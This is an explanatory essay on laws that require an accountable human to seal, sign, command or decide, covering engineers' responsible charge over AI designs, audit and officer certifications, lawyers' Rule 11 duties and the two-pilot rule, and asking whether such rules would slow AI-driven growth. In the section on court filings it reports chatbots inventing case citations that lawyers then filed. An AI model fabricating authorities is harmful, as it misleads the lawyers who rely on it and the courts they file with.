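# Laws that require an accountable human to sign, command or decide, and whether they would slow AI-driven growth

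## What the law requires of a human, and why it matters for growth

Under many laws, an act takes effect only when a particular human signs, commands or decides it. For example, an engineer must seal the drawings of a bridge, an auditor must sign the opinion on a company's accounts, two pilots must sit in the cockpit of an airliner, and a judge must give judgment. Legislators wrote many of these rules when only a person could do the work. AI systems now do a growing part of it, but the rules still require a person, whether or not one is still needed.

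If an AI system designed a new public high school in Texas and no person drafted or checked any of the work, the school district could not legally build it, however good the design. Under Texas's engineering code, an official who enforces engineering law may accept a plan only if an engineer prepared it, "as evidenced by the engineer's seal". The code also forbids the state and its local governments to construct a public work that affects health, welfare or safety unless an engineer prepared the plans and an engineer directly supervises the construction.

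The word "prepared" doesn't fit a machine-made design well, and the boards that license engineers have begun to address this. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noted a nationwide increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. It sent its licensees a position statement, not yet part of Idaho law, under which the licensed professional keeps ultimate responsibility and independently checks the output. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), also considered cases where AI produces the final product. Even then, the engineer must keep responsible charge, which is the direct control and personal supervision that US law demands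 before anyone seals a document. Neither board bars AI-generated designs, but both keep a licensed engineer responsible for them.

### Signing, presence and decision

From here on, a *human requirement* means a legal rule that an act is lawful or valid only if an identified natural person (a human being, not a company) signs it, is in command of it or decides it. It comes in three forms. Under a *signing requirement*, a person must certify work and answer for it, whoever or whatever produced it. Under a *presence requirement*, a person must occupy a post while a machine operates, as a pilot does with the autopilot on. Under a *decision requirement*, a person must personally make the choice that has legal force, as a judge does.

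*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sorts the legal privileges of humans into five groups. This list is broader than the forms above, and a single form can fall into more than one group.

| Rinehart's group | Examples he gives | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Licences for therapists, crane operators, pharmacists | Occupational licence |
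| Humans must be involved | Two crew members on a US freight train | Presence requirement |
| Who decides | A doctor makes the final diagnosis | Decision requirement |
| Who controls the machine | Pilot and copilot on a commercial aeroplane | Presence requirement |
| Who bears responsibility | Company officers certify regulatory filings; a broker-dealer supervises its trading algorithms | Signing requirement for the filings; duty to monitor for the algorithms |

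The fit is imperfect, since the last group holds two quite different rules. A filing is defective unless an officer certifies it, whereas nobody at the brokerage approves each trade. Some staffing laws also fall outside the definition. Rinehart reports that Rhode Island requires grocery stores to run at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts. Any cashier can satisfy that ratio, and the cashier does not command the machines or answer for them.

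Legislatures are still adding human requirements. Rinehart counts seven US states that in the past year passed laws requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) reports that only a human chartered accountant can certify a company's financial statements in India, though AI can draft the numbers. The paper also describes an almost accidental requirement that a human be present. India's road-traffic statute, written before anyone classified levels of automation, assumes a driver in effective control of the vehicle. Legal commentators read it as ruling out fully driverless cars, since no other Indian statute assigns liability to software when there is no driver.

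### Licences, preferences and duties to monitor

An occupational licence limits who may do the work, while a human requirement sets what must happen before the work counts. The Texas code contains both. A firm may practise engineering only if engineers carry on the practice, and, separately, officials may accept only sealed plans. The difference matters a good deal once software can do the work, because a licence rule, read strictly, reserves every hour of a job for people, while a signing requirement may reserve only the end of it. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, break the preparation of a tax return into gathering the client's documents, computing the income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the return for submission. A law that required a human signature would reserve the last of these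 tasks for a person, and the review too if regulators took the signature seriously.

Licences are the more widespread of the two. By Rinehart's figure, about a fifth of US jobs require formal certification. Courts also apply licence rules to new technology. A federal court in North Carolina, for example, upheld the state's restriction on drone operators whose maps and models counted as unlicensed surveying. A licence rule can therefore exclude a machine more completely than a signature rule does, but it can also allow one if the regulator treats the licensed person supervising the software as the one practising.

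Customers sometimes want a human for reasons unrelated to law. Chess is the standard example. Susskind notes in *What will remain for people to do* that machines have beaten the best human players since 1997, yet human chess is more popular than ever because spectators care about who is playing as well as the result. He distinguishes this preference from the belief that a person *ought* to do a task. That belief is one reason a legislature might require a human.

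Customers' preference for human work can weaken as machines improve. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes an October 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 US adults about a wide range of jobs drawn from a list of 940 occupations. Respondents supported automation in 30% of occupations with AI as it was then, and in 58% when the researchers described an AI that clearly outperformed people at lower cost. In both cases, they opposed automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These answers were hypothetical, and what people would pay for might differ. But a legal requirement for a human, unlike a preference, also binds customers who would happily use the machine and save the fee.

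The third related duty is the duty to monitor. The usual terms, "human in the loop" and "human oversight", are of little use here because people apply them both to an official who must approve every case and to an engineer who watches a dashboard. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision without the human's contribution. If it would not, the human is a necessary link, which the paper calls a gate. If the process runs by default and the human can stop or change it, the human is a switch. A computer that acts once a person approves has a gate, and one that acts unless a person vetoes within ten seconds has a switch, even though the two can look close on a scale of automation. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine.

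European law has an example of each. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which lawyers commonly read as requiring a person within the decision. The EU's AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a working switch. They add that the switch may protect people better. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without looking satisfies the wording of the data protection rule but oversees nothing. Approval given without an examination that could have changed the result is *nominal review*. It matters for growth as much as for safety because it takes almost no time.

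Signing and decision requirements are gates. Presence requirements are harder to classify, because the answer depends on what one counts as the process. An airliner may not depart without its pilots, so they are a gate for the flight as a whole. Once the autopilot is flying, the aircraft holds its course without them, so they are a switch for each small correction. Baum and Laux make the same point about a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes but picks its own route. A presence requirement therefore takes a fixed amount of human time per operation, however many decisions the machine makes. A duty only to monitor may take less, because one person may be able to watch a hundred machines.

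### How one required person could matter to a whole economy

William Baumol found that activities with slow productivity growth become relatively more expensive and can absorb a growing share of spending, an effect known as *cost disease*. Wages cause this. Suppose an economy has two products, tables and engineers' reviews, each takes an hour of work, and everyone earns $50 an hour. A table and a review then cost $50 each. Now machines let a worker make ten tables an hour, while a review still takes an hour. If tables still sell for $50, table-makers bring in $500 an hour, and the review firms must pay about as much or lose their staff, so a review now costs about $500. A household that buys one of each used to spend half its money on the review and now spends about 91% ($500 out of $550).

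A review still takes an hour, and nobody is poorer, because an hour's pay now buys ten tables instead of one and as many reviews as before. But one table and one review together used to take two hours of work and now take 1.1, so a tenfold improvement in table-making has not quite doubled the output of pairs. Even if tables took no labour at all, each pair would still need an hour for the review, so output could at most double.

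In that last case the review is a *weak link*, a task that production cannot do without, so its scarcity limits total output however abundant the other inputs are. This idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, applies it to software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. If AI made all software free, output would rise, but people would still need energy, land and physical goods, which free software does not directly supply. Similarly, Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

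How much a weak link limits output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The household above insisted on one review per table, so its elasticity was zero. If it could manage almost as well with fewer reviews and many tables, its elasticity would be high and the price of reviews would hardly matter to it. When the elasticity is below 1, an input that becomes scarce and expensive takes a growing share of spending and holds back total output. When it is above 1, buyers switch to other inputs fast enough that the share shrinks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the elasticity among tasks in the US economy is substantially below 1, and in their simulations growth explodes only when the last weak links have been automated.

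A legal requirement for a human looks alarming because it stays until a legislature, a regulator or a court removes it, whereas most weak links are technical and engineers can work on them. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) expected bottlenecks to command high prices, including "the places that we reserve for humans for whatever reason". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the true bottleneck to growth is now the cost of human verification rather than the cost of automation. Its argument covers all checks, including those that firms make for their own protection. A signing requirement could keep firms paying for human checks even after machines had learned to check better.

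This reasoning is incomplete, though. The elasticity of substitution is close to zero for one school, because extra drawings can't make up for a missing seal, but it is higher for the economy, because people can spend their money on things that need no seal. A task can also be indispensable without being scarce, just as every letter needs an address but writing addresses does not delay the mail.

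### Three separate questions

Rinehart concludes that lawmakers' answers about the boundary between people and machines "will determine how deeply AI transforms the economy". His examples show only that the law keeps many tasks human, not that those tasks limit output or provide many people with paid work. On paid work, Susskind cautions that even if some tasks remain for labour, we cannot infer how much demand there will be for them or whether the wages will be enough to live on.

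A law can reserve a task for a human without slowing growth much or preserving many jobs. One example is the requirement that a company officer certify regulatory filings. Suppose AI keeps the books, drafts the filing and finds the errors, all better than the finance department did. The officer must still sign, but a company makes only a few such filings a year, and cheaper drafting gives it no reason to make more. Even if the officer spends two full days reading each one, work in the factories and laboratories continues in the meantime. The rule also creates little employment, because the officer already had a job, and the accountants who used to prepare the figures may still lose theirs.

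The engineer's seal on the Texas school could turn out differently, because cheap design might lead clients to order many more buildings. The outcome would then depend on *review time*, the human working time that the law, as enforced, requires for each signature, operation or decision. An engineer who works 2,000 hours a year can seal 100 designs if each takes twenty hours to review, and 2,000 if each takes one hour.

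## Signing and certifying: engineers, auditors and company officers

An engineer might need one hour or twenty to review a machine-made design, depending on what the licensing board expects the engineer to know about it. The rules below determine review time by specifying what a signer must know and do before signing, and none sets a minimum number of hours. These requirements vary widely. North Carolina's engineering board expects an engineer to be able to reproduce an AI system's output without AI, while a chief executive may certify accounts that no single person could recompute.

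### What an engineer must do before sealing a drawing

Each US state licenses its own engineers, and many of the state rules depend on the concept of responsible charge. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023), which the board amended in May 2024, sets out the steps in some detail. An engineer must first be competent in the specific technical field, by education or experience. If a project reaches beyond that field, the engineer may take on only the familiar part, and other licensed people must do the rest. For example, a structural engineer who works on a school but has no electrical training can't seal its wiring plans.

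An engineer who delegates any of the work needs "full professional knowledge of and control over the work". The engineer must have the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, and must use it on the drafts as well as the finished product. The engineer must also personally know the project's scope, limits and special requirements, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show proficiency. The engineer accepts full responsibility and keeps the calculations, drawings and other records. The burden of proof lies with the engineer, so if a complaint arrives three years later and there are no records, the board does not have to prove that nobody checked the design. Whatever the board does, a person injured by a negligent design can usually sue the engineer personally, even if the engineer works for a company.

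Until 2024, a North Carolina engineer could exercise responsible charge only over employees. In *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, Tripp (2024), the licensing board's lawyer, explained that engineers may now supervise subcontractors too, but must keep records showing how they did it. Tripp also reprinted a former board member's ten-question test, and some of the questions are hard to apply to software. An engineer can more or less become familiar with a program's capabilities, but "Did you train the individual(s)?" has no sensible answer when a technology company trained the model. The closest North Carolina comes to a figure for review time is the question of whether the engineer spent enough time during the work to understand the details.

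Other states describe the same duty differently. Oregon's administrative rule *Responsible Charge* lists acts that show supervision and control, including choosing the method of work, talking to clients, reviewing designs and correcting errors. *Minnesota Rules 1805.1600* (2019) describes the supervisor as someone whose "professional skill and judgment are embodied in the plans". An engineer who accepted a finished AI design unchanged might struggle to meet that description, even after checking it carefully, because most of the judgment in the plans would be the AI's.

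The strictest version is in *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The society holds that an engineer who reviews someone else's finished drawings, without having taken part in the design, was never in responsible charge. NSPE's ethics board applied this to a public agency whose staff had decided how to repair each stretch of its underground utility lines. The agency hired a firm to draw up the plans, then asked the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified to design such repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but had made none of the engineering decisions and had never received the data on the condition of the lines. The board concluded that sealing the drawings would be unethical. An engineer who receives a complete design from an AI system is in much the same position, unless he or she set the requirements and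 had the data.

The society has relaxed its standard before, though. In a 1986 case, a chief engineer had too many projects to review each one in detail, and the ethics board held that he could not seal plans he had neither prepared nor reviewed in detail. Engineers objected that this clashed with normal practice. In 1990, the board accepted a review in "some detail", reasoning that its code must not impose an impossible standard. The opinion on the utility lines uses both phrases, so the required depth is still rather vague. These opinions are a professional society's guidance, not law, but they show a profession adjusting the depth of review to the volume of work.

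### How boards punish engineers who lend their seals

*Disciplinary & Administrative Actions* (2025), from the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, includes the case of a Houston engineer who sealed work he had neither done nor directly supervised. The board suspended his licence for two years, with the second year on probation, fined him $2,000 and required him to take an ethics course. He had also used his seal without a valid licence and helped unlicensed people to practise, so we can't tell how much of the penalty was for the lack of supervision.

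*A Tough Lesson*, an article by PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, describes a Kentucky case in which an engineer sealed a plan by a drafting technician who was not under his control. The engineer had not known the project existed until someone asked him to sign. He paid $5,000 and had to take a 60-hour ethics course.

Gilbert (2026), in *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, reported that a US Virgin Islands engineer with no surveyor's licence let a colleague put his seal on land surveys. The engineer had not reviewed the surveys or visited the properties. A student had generated the seal on a computer, with the engineer's name misspelled, and the colleague kept it in his template for every survey. The board suspended both men for six months in January 2026, more than two and a half years after the complaint. Cases like this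 show that engineers break the rule if they let their seal be used on work they haven't reviewed, but not how quick a review a board would accept.

Such cases are also rare. Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for the North Carolina board, counted 41,369 licensees, 82.3% of them engineers. The board had 164 disciplinary cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and 29% concerned engineers. That is about 48 cases among 34,000 engineers, or one for every 700, for violations of every kind. The board started only 12% of all its cases, and the public brought 40%. An engineer who seals good AI designs after a glance is therefore unlikely to hear from the board, since nobody would have a reason to complain.

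### How boards have applied the rule to AI

The statement that Idaho's board sent to its licensees came from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of the US licensing boards. NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025) records that 67 of the council's 69 member boards attended the August 2025 annual meeting, which opened with workshops on AI. That year NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10, on the responsible use of AI. It allows AI to assist professional judgment but not replace it, and requires licensed professionals to oversee and validate "all critical processes". They must check the output independently before anyone uses it, and document the methods, data sources and assumptions. They may not use AI to work outside their own competence.

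The statement binds engineers only in states that adopt it. Idaho had not adopted it when its Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated the text in January 2026, but the board told licensees that more guidance or regulation might follow. NCEES urged the state boards to write their own.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors had already decided that it needed no new rules for AI. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. The engineer should review the output to make sure it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. The opinion does not require the engineer to reproduce the output or take part in generating it.

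The fullest worked example also comes from the ethics board. In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer whose mentor has just retired uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and design documents for changes to the groundwater infrastructure. For the report, the engineer prompts the software several times, checks the key facts against journal articles and edits the wording. The engineer only skims the design documents and adjusts them to the site, and the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them.

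The ethics board accepted that the report was prepared under the engineer's direction and control, but faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and omitting technical citations. It held that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the design documents, and wrote that AI-made technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". It compared the software to an intern, whose supervisor sets the constraints and challenges the result before accepting it.

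The board repeated NSPE's rule that reviewing documents after they are prepared is not enough, yet it approved the report largely because of the thorough review that followed the AI draft. NSPE may require only that a human set the task and then check the result thoroughly. When software produces a design in four minutes, an engineer has little chance to supervise the work in progress.

US rules seem to have changed little later in 2026. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions for the August annual meeting. None has AI in its title, although most of the titles give only the number of the clause to be amended. The committees worried more about forged seals. Fraudsters on freelance websites sell drawings under real engineers' names and licence numbers, and one committee put off revising the model sealing rule until somebody finds better security than the seal alone.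 Another proposed defining a seal as a mark showing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document", which would still tie the seal to a particular person.

Professional bodies took the same view. *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026), a study from the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US trade association for engineering firms, reports interviews with 21 people, including licensing officials, insurers, clients and technology vendors. Every group said the engineer stays responsible for the work, however much AI went into it. The researchers chose participants for their experience, so the study doesn't measure opinion across the profession. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) also leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer.

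The most specific new guidance comes from PEGNL, which regulates engineers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador and approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May. Engineers must test an AI tool on problems with known answers, look for conditions in which it fails, and record what they did. They must tell clients when AI use materially influences a deliverable, and they can't blame the software in disciplinary proceedings.

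### A design that no engineer could reproduce

The strictest demand on AI-assisted work is still the one the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved in July 2025. An engineer who uses AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", oversee all the data that goes into the program, and use only data that a licensee has verified. The board issued this as a guideline on its existing rule, but its staff teach it as a requirement. Evans's slides read "Work must be reproducible without AI".

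Suppose an AI system searches ten million layouts for a footbridge and returns a truss that uses 30% less steel than any an engineer would have drawn. The meaning of "output" determines whether a North Carolina engineer may seal the design.

If the output is the layout itself, the engineer would have to be able to arrive at that truss without AI. No engineer could search ten million layouts by hand. The guideline rules out only AI programs, so ordinary optimisation software might find a similar layout, but it would not find a sufficiently unusual one. In that case, the engineer could not lawfully seal the lighter bridge, even if it were shown to be safe.

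If the output is the set of calculations showing that the bridge is safe, the problem mostly disappears, because checking a design is often much easier than finding a good one. The engineer can take the finished truss design, compute the forces in each member with conventional structural software, and check them against the building code. Under this reading, an engineer may seal a design that no human could have found, provided a human can check it without AI.

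A third kind of design fails on both readings. An example would be a building whose safety depends on an AI controller that shifts weights during an earthquake, and whose behaviour only another AI model can predict. The engineer would have no independent calculation to reproduce. An engineer in Texas might argue that extensive testing amounts to a review for accuracy, but in North Carolina the engineer would have to leave the design unsealed.

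The wording favours the first, stricter reading. Under the guideline, engineers should also be able to have results "fully understood, replicated, and, if necessary, reproduced", so reproduction apparently means more than understanding. But a board that investigates after complaints would probably accept a complete set of independent calculations, because those address the danger to the public. PEGNL, facing the same difficulty, accepted that nobody can fully verify a tool whose internal logic is hidden, which includes most products built on large language models. It instead requires closer professional oversight and independent review of the output.

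The words "be capable of" matter most for review time. They mean that an engineer does not have to redo every design, which would take as long as designing without AI. But the engineer has the burden of proving this ability, and the surest way to do so is to have redone at least the critical parts. The strict reading also excludes the best machine designs altogether, and hiring more engineers would not change that.

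### Drone maps and the reach of a licence

North Carolina's board also licenses surveyors, and a dispute over drone maps shows how much work a licence can reserve for its holders. Michael Jones, a photographer, flew drones over land and offered clients aerial maps and three-dimensional models, which software stitched together from his pictures. The board told him that making maps with measurable distances and location data was surveying, and he had no surveyor's licence. A disclaimer that the maps were not legal surveys did not exempt him. In 2021 he sued, arguing that the First Amendment protects making and sharing images as speech.

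A federal district court ruled for the board in 2023. In *360 Virtual Drone Services v. Ritter* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit agreed, holding that the licensing law regulates professional conduct and restricts speech only incidentally. The courts did not require the state to prove that his maps were wrong.

Software already did most of the map-making in this case, but the state could still require a licensed surveyor. A company that sells AI-made maps in North Carolina could hire one, and the surveyor would have to exercise responsible charge over every map that counts as surveying. Under the board's rule, the review would take as long as it does for any other survey. The company can't sell cheap, unofficial maps to customers who would be content with them.

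### Who signs an audit opinion

An audit opinion is an independent accountant's judgment on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture. For companies listed in the United States, the accounting firm signs the opinion in its own name. But the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these audits, makes one person, the engagement partner, responsible for the audit and requires the firm to disclose that partner's name in a public filing. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires the person responsible for the audit, called the senior statutory auditor, to sign in his or her own name on the firm's behalf.

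Under the PCAOB's supervision standard, the partner, with help from senior staff, must tell the team what to do, have them raise significant problems, and review whether their work supports the conclusions. The partner does not redo the audit or read every working paper, and the amount of supervision depends on the risk of error and the skill of the staff. The international standard, ISA 220, requires the partner to be "sufficiently and appropriately involved throughout the audit" and to personally review the documents on significant matters and judgments. For a listed company, a second experienced auditor must also review the main judgments and approve the release of the audit opinion. So an American audit of a listed company requires at least two people to examine the important questions, no matter how much of the testing is automated.

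Auditors have long signed opinions on accounts after checking only a sample of transactions, and AI may let them examine more. Software can test every invoice where a team once tested sixty. PCAOB amendments on this kind of analysis apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a test flags unusual items, the auditor must investigate whether they point to a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. This can add human work, because flagging just 0.1% of a million invoices produces a thousand queries. The auditor may group the queries or use software to sort them, but can't ignore them.

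The Financial Reporting Council, the UK audit regulator, published guidance in June 2025 on using AI in audits and documenting that use. At the same time, it reported on how the six largest firms approve automated tools and found that they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. The guidance left responsibility with the human auditor. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* describes the same division in practice, with software reading invoices, reconciling bank accounts and preparing tax returns, and the chartered accountant mostly validating the results and signing.

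Auditors, too, sometimes sign without doing the work. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred the audit firm BF Borgers from public-company work over failures in audits and reviews behind more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and recorded reviews that had not happened. The firm and its owner paid $14 million. Staff faked this supervision without AI, but a system that writes convincing working papers would make such fraud easier to commit and harder to spot.

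### Company officers who certify the accounts

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. Each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Nobody else may sign for them under a power of attorney.

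A large company records millions of transactions in a quarter, and no officer could recompute the accounts, with or without AI. Congress instead made officers answer for the system that produces the numbers. They must certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, that they have evaluated how well the disclosure controls work, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management. Many companies support these certifications with a chain of internal certificates, in which each division's managers vouch for their own figures.

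Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the act's requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to twenty years and $5 million. But prosecutors must prove knowledge, which is difficult. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under this provision, said that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Another section of the act lets the SEC make the chief executive and finance chief repay bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct forces the company to restate its accounts, whether or not they knew of it. Courts have applied this to officers who did nothing wrong themselves.

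AI fits easily into this arrangement. If an AI system kept all the books, the officers would have to evaluate its controls by testing the system, restricting access to it and comparing its figures with bank records. They would not have to understand each entry or reproduce the totals. The certificate would still be useful, because the two officers who sign it would have a lot to lose and therefore a reason to ask whether the system works.

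### Lawyers' signatures on court filings

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion in a US federal civil case, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. By filing the document, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence or probably will.

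This duty became well known after lawyers filed documents citing court decisions that chatbots had invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who signed the filing had not done the research or read any of the cases his colleague gave him. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Penalties have since become harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama found that fines were not deterring lawyers from citing invented cases. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

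If a lawyer takes ten minutes to find and read the relevant part of each cited source, checking a brief with thirty citations takes five hours. Better AI would make invented cases rare, but the lawyer must still make a reasonable inquiry. A judge might eventually accept that it is reasonable to rely on a citation checker with an excellent record, which would cut the five hours to minutes without changing the rule.

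### What each signer must know

| Signer | What the signer must know or have done | What the review time grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, North Carolina | Control the work throughout; be able to reproduce AI output without AI | Number and complexity of designs |
| Engineer, Texas | Directly supervise the work; check that AI output is complete and accurate | Number and complexity of designs |
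| Audit partner | Direct the team; review significant matters and judgments | Number of audits and the risks in each |
| Chief executive and finance chief | Review the report; evaluate the controls behind it | Number of reporting periods, and changes to the controls |
| Lawyer in federal court | Make a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts | Number of filings and of claims in each |

Review time differs between the rows mainly because the signatures cover different things. A company officer vouches for a system and signs on a schedule that does not depend on the number of transactions. Engineers and lawyers vouch for each product separately, so if AI leads to ten times as many designs and briefs, ten times as many need review. Personal stakes do not explain the differences, because they are high in every row. An officer who risks prison may spend a couple of days on a filing, while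 an engineer who risks a suspension may have to spend weeks on a design.

Review time per design could fall if boards let engineers vouch for a design system as company officers vouch for their controls. An engineer would test the software thoroughly once, as PEGNL already requires, and then examine only a sample of its designs. But PEGNL still expects an independent check of the software's output. Sampling would also be hard to reconcile with North Carolina's rule that the engineer must personally know the scope and limits of every project that carries the seal.

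## Being in command: pilots, train crews and ships' masters

When the law requires people to be present while a machine runs, review time is the machine's running time multiplied by the number of people required. A ten-hour flight that must have two pilots takes twenty hours of pilots' time, even if the autopilot never makes a mistake. An engineer with better tools, by contrast, may be able to review a design in one hour instead of twenty, and the seal is just as valid.

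A remote operator who supervises ten vehicles from a control room for ten hours spends an average of one hour on each, a twentieth of the human time the airliner needs. If the software improves and the vehicles need help half as often, the operator might manage twenty of them, or half an hour each. The airliner will still need twenty hours of pilot time until the law changes, so ten times as many flights will need ten times as many pilots.

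Twenty hours is a modest amount of time when divided among the passengers. For each hour in the air, two pilots spend 24 seconds per passenger on a 300-seat airliner, but more than 13 minutes per passenger on a nine-seater. A presence requirement therefore adds the most crew time per passenger on small vehicles. Airlines can reduce that time by flying larger aircraft, and railways by running longer trains, but air taxi operators do not have that option.

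### The two-pilot rule

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots" for US airlines, with one of them in command. The wording was the same in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations. The same section bars one person from filling two required posts at once, so an airline can't argue that a captain with good software is doing both jobs. The rule is slightly looser for charter and commuter operators, which need a second pilot when the aircraft has ten or more passenger seats, according to *§ 135.99 Composition of flight crew* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

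European law sets a similar threshold. For flights on instruments or at night, the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.200 Composition of flight crew*, which Britain inherited from the EU, requires two pilots on every turbojet and on any turboprop with more than nine passenger seats.

Separate rules on aircraft design require the manufacturer to establish the smallest crew that can fly each type safely, and airlines may not use a smaller one. The US criteria include the workload of navigating and communicating, how far the aircraft's systems can isolate their own faults, and what happens if a crew member becomes incapacitated. That last criterion applies wherever the operating rules require two pilots, so in effect one pilot must already be able to land an airliner alone in an emergency.

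A manufacturer with an excellent autopilot would therefore have to satisfy the design rules and persuade governments to change the operating rules. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, concluded that the European design standard could in principle allow a single pilot if the operating rule were removed. They gave the number of people on board as one of the main reasons for that rule. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as the small aircraft that one pilot may fly.

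### The European study of smaller crews

The push to change the rule has come mainly from manufacturers. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reported in February 2023 that Airbus and Dassault wanted to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, with two in the cockpit for take-off and landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was then considering limited approval as early as 2027.

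EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which published its results in June 2025. The study covered two concepts. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests. In *single-pilot operations*, only one pilot is on board. The researchers tested the first concept in simulators and examined the second on paper.

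European rules let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up properly, while the other flies. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, studied a much longer absence in simulators, where the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. They also interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and reviewed earlier research.

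Incapacitation was the hardest problem. In an earlier simulation that the report cites, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the colleague beside them had fallen ill. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors could not match this, especially when the pilot was confused or drowsy but still conscious. Pilots in the survey reported noticing such subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, so the figure probably includes ordinary exhaustion, but that also matters if nobody else is awake.

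The companion report on single-pilot flight cites US accident data from the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and other on-demand flights, and 32 people died, all of them on flights with one pilot. On scheduled airliners, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The data predate small aircraft that can land themselves when a passenger presses a button, but they explain why regulators think of the second pilot as a backup.

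When one pilot sleeps, the other gets bored, and the sleeper may think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The test procedure barred the returning pilot from all decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this hard to obey, particularly when that pilot was the captain. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, but few crews took part, and the returning pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

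A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one participant chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned. A lone pilot also has to stay strapped in, though healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours.

The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is a weaker claim than saying the idea is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. EASA had put the burden of proof on whoever wanted fewer people in the cockpit, so missing evidence counted against the change.

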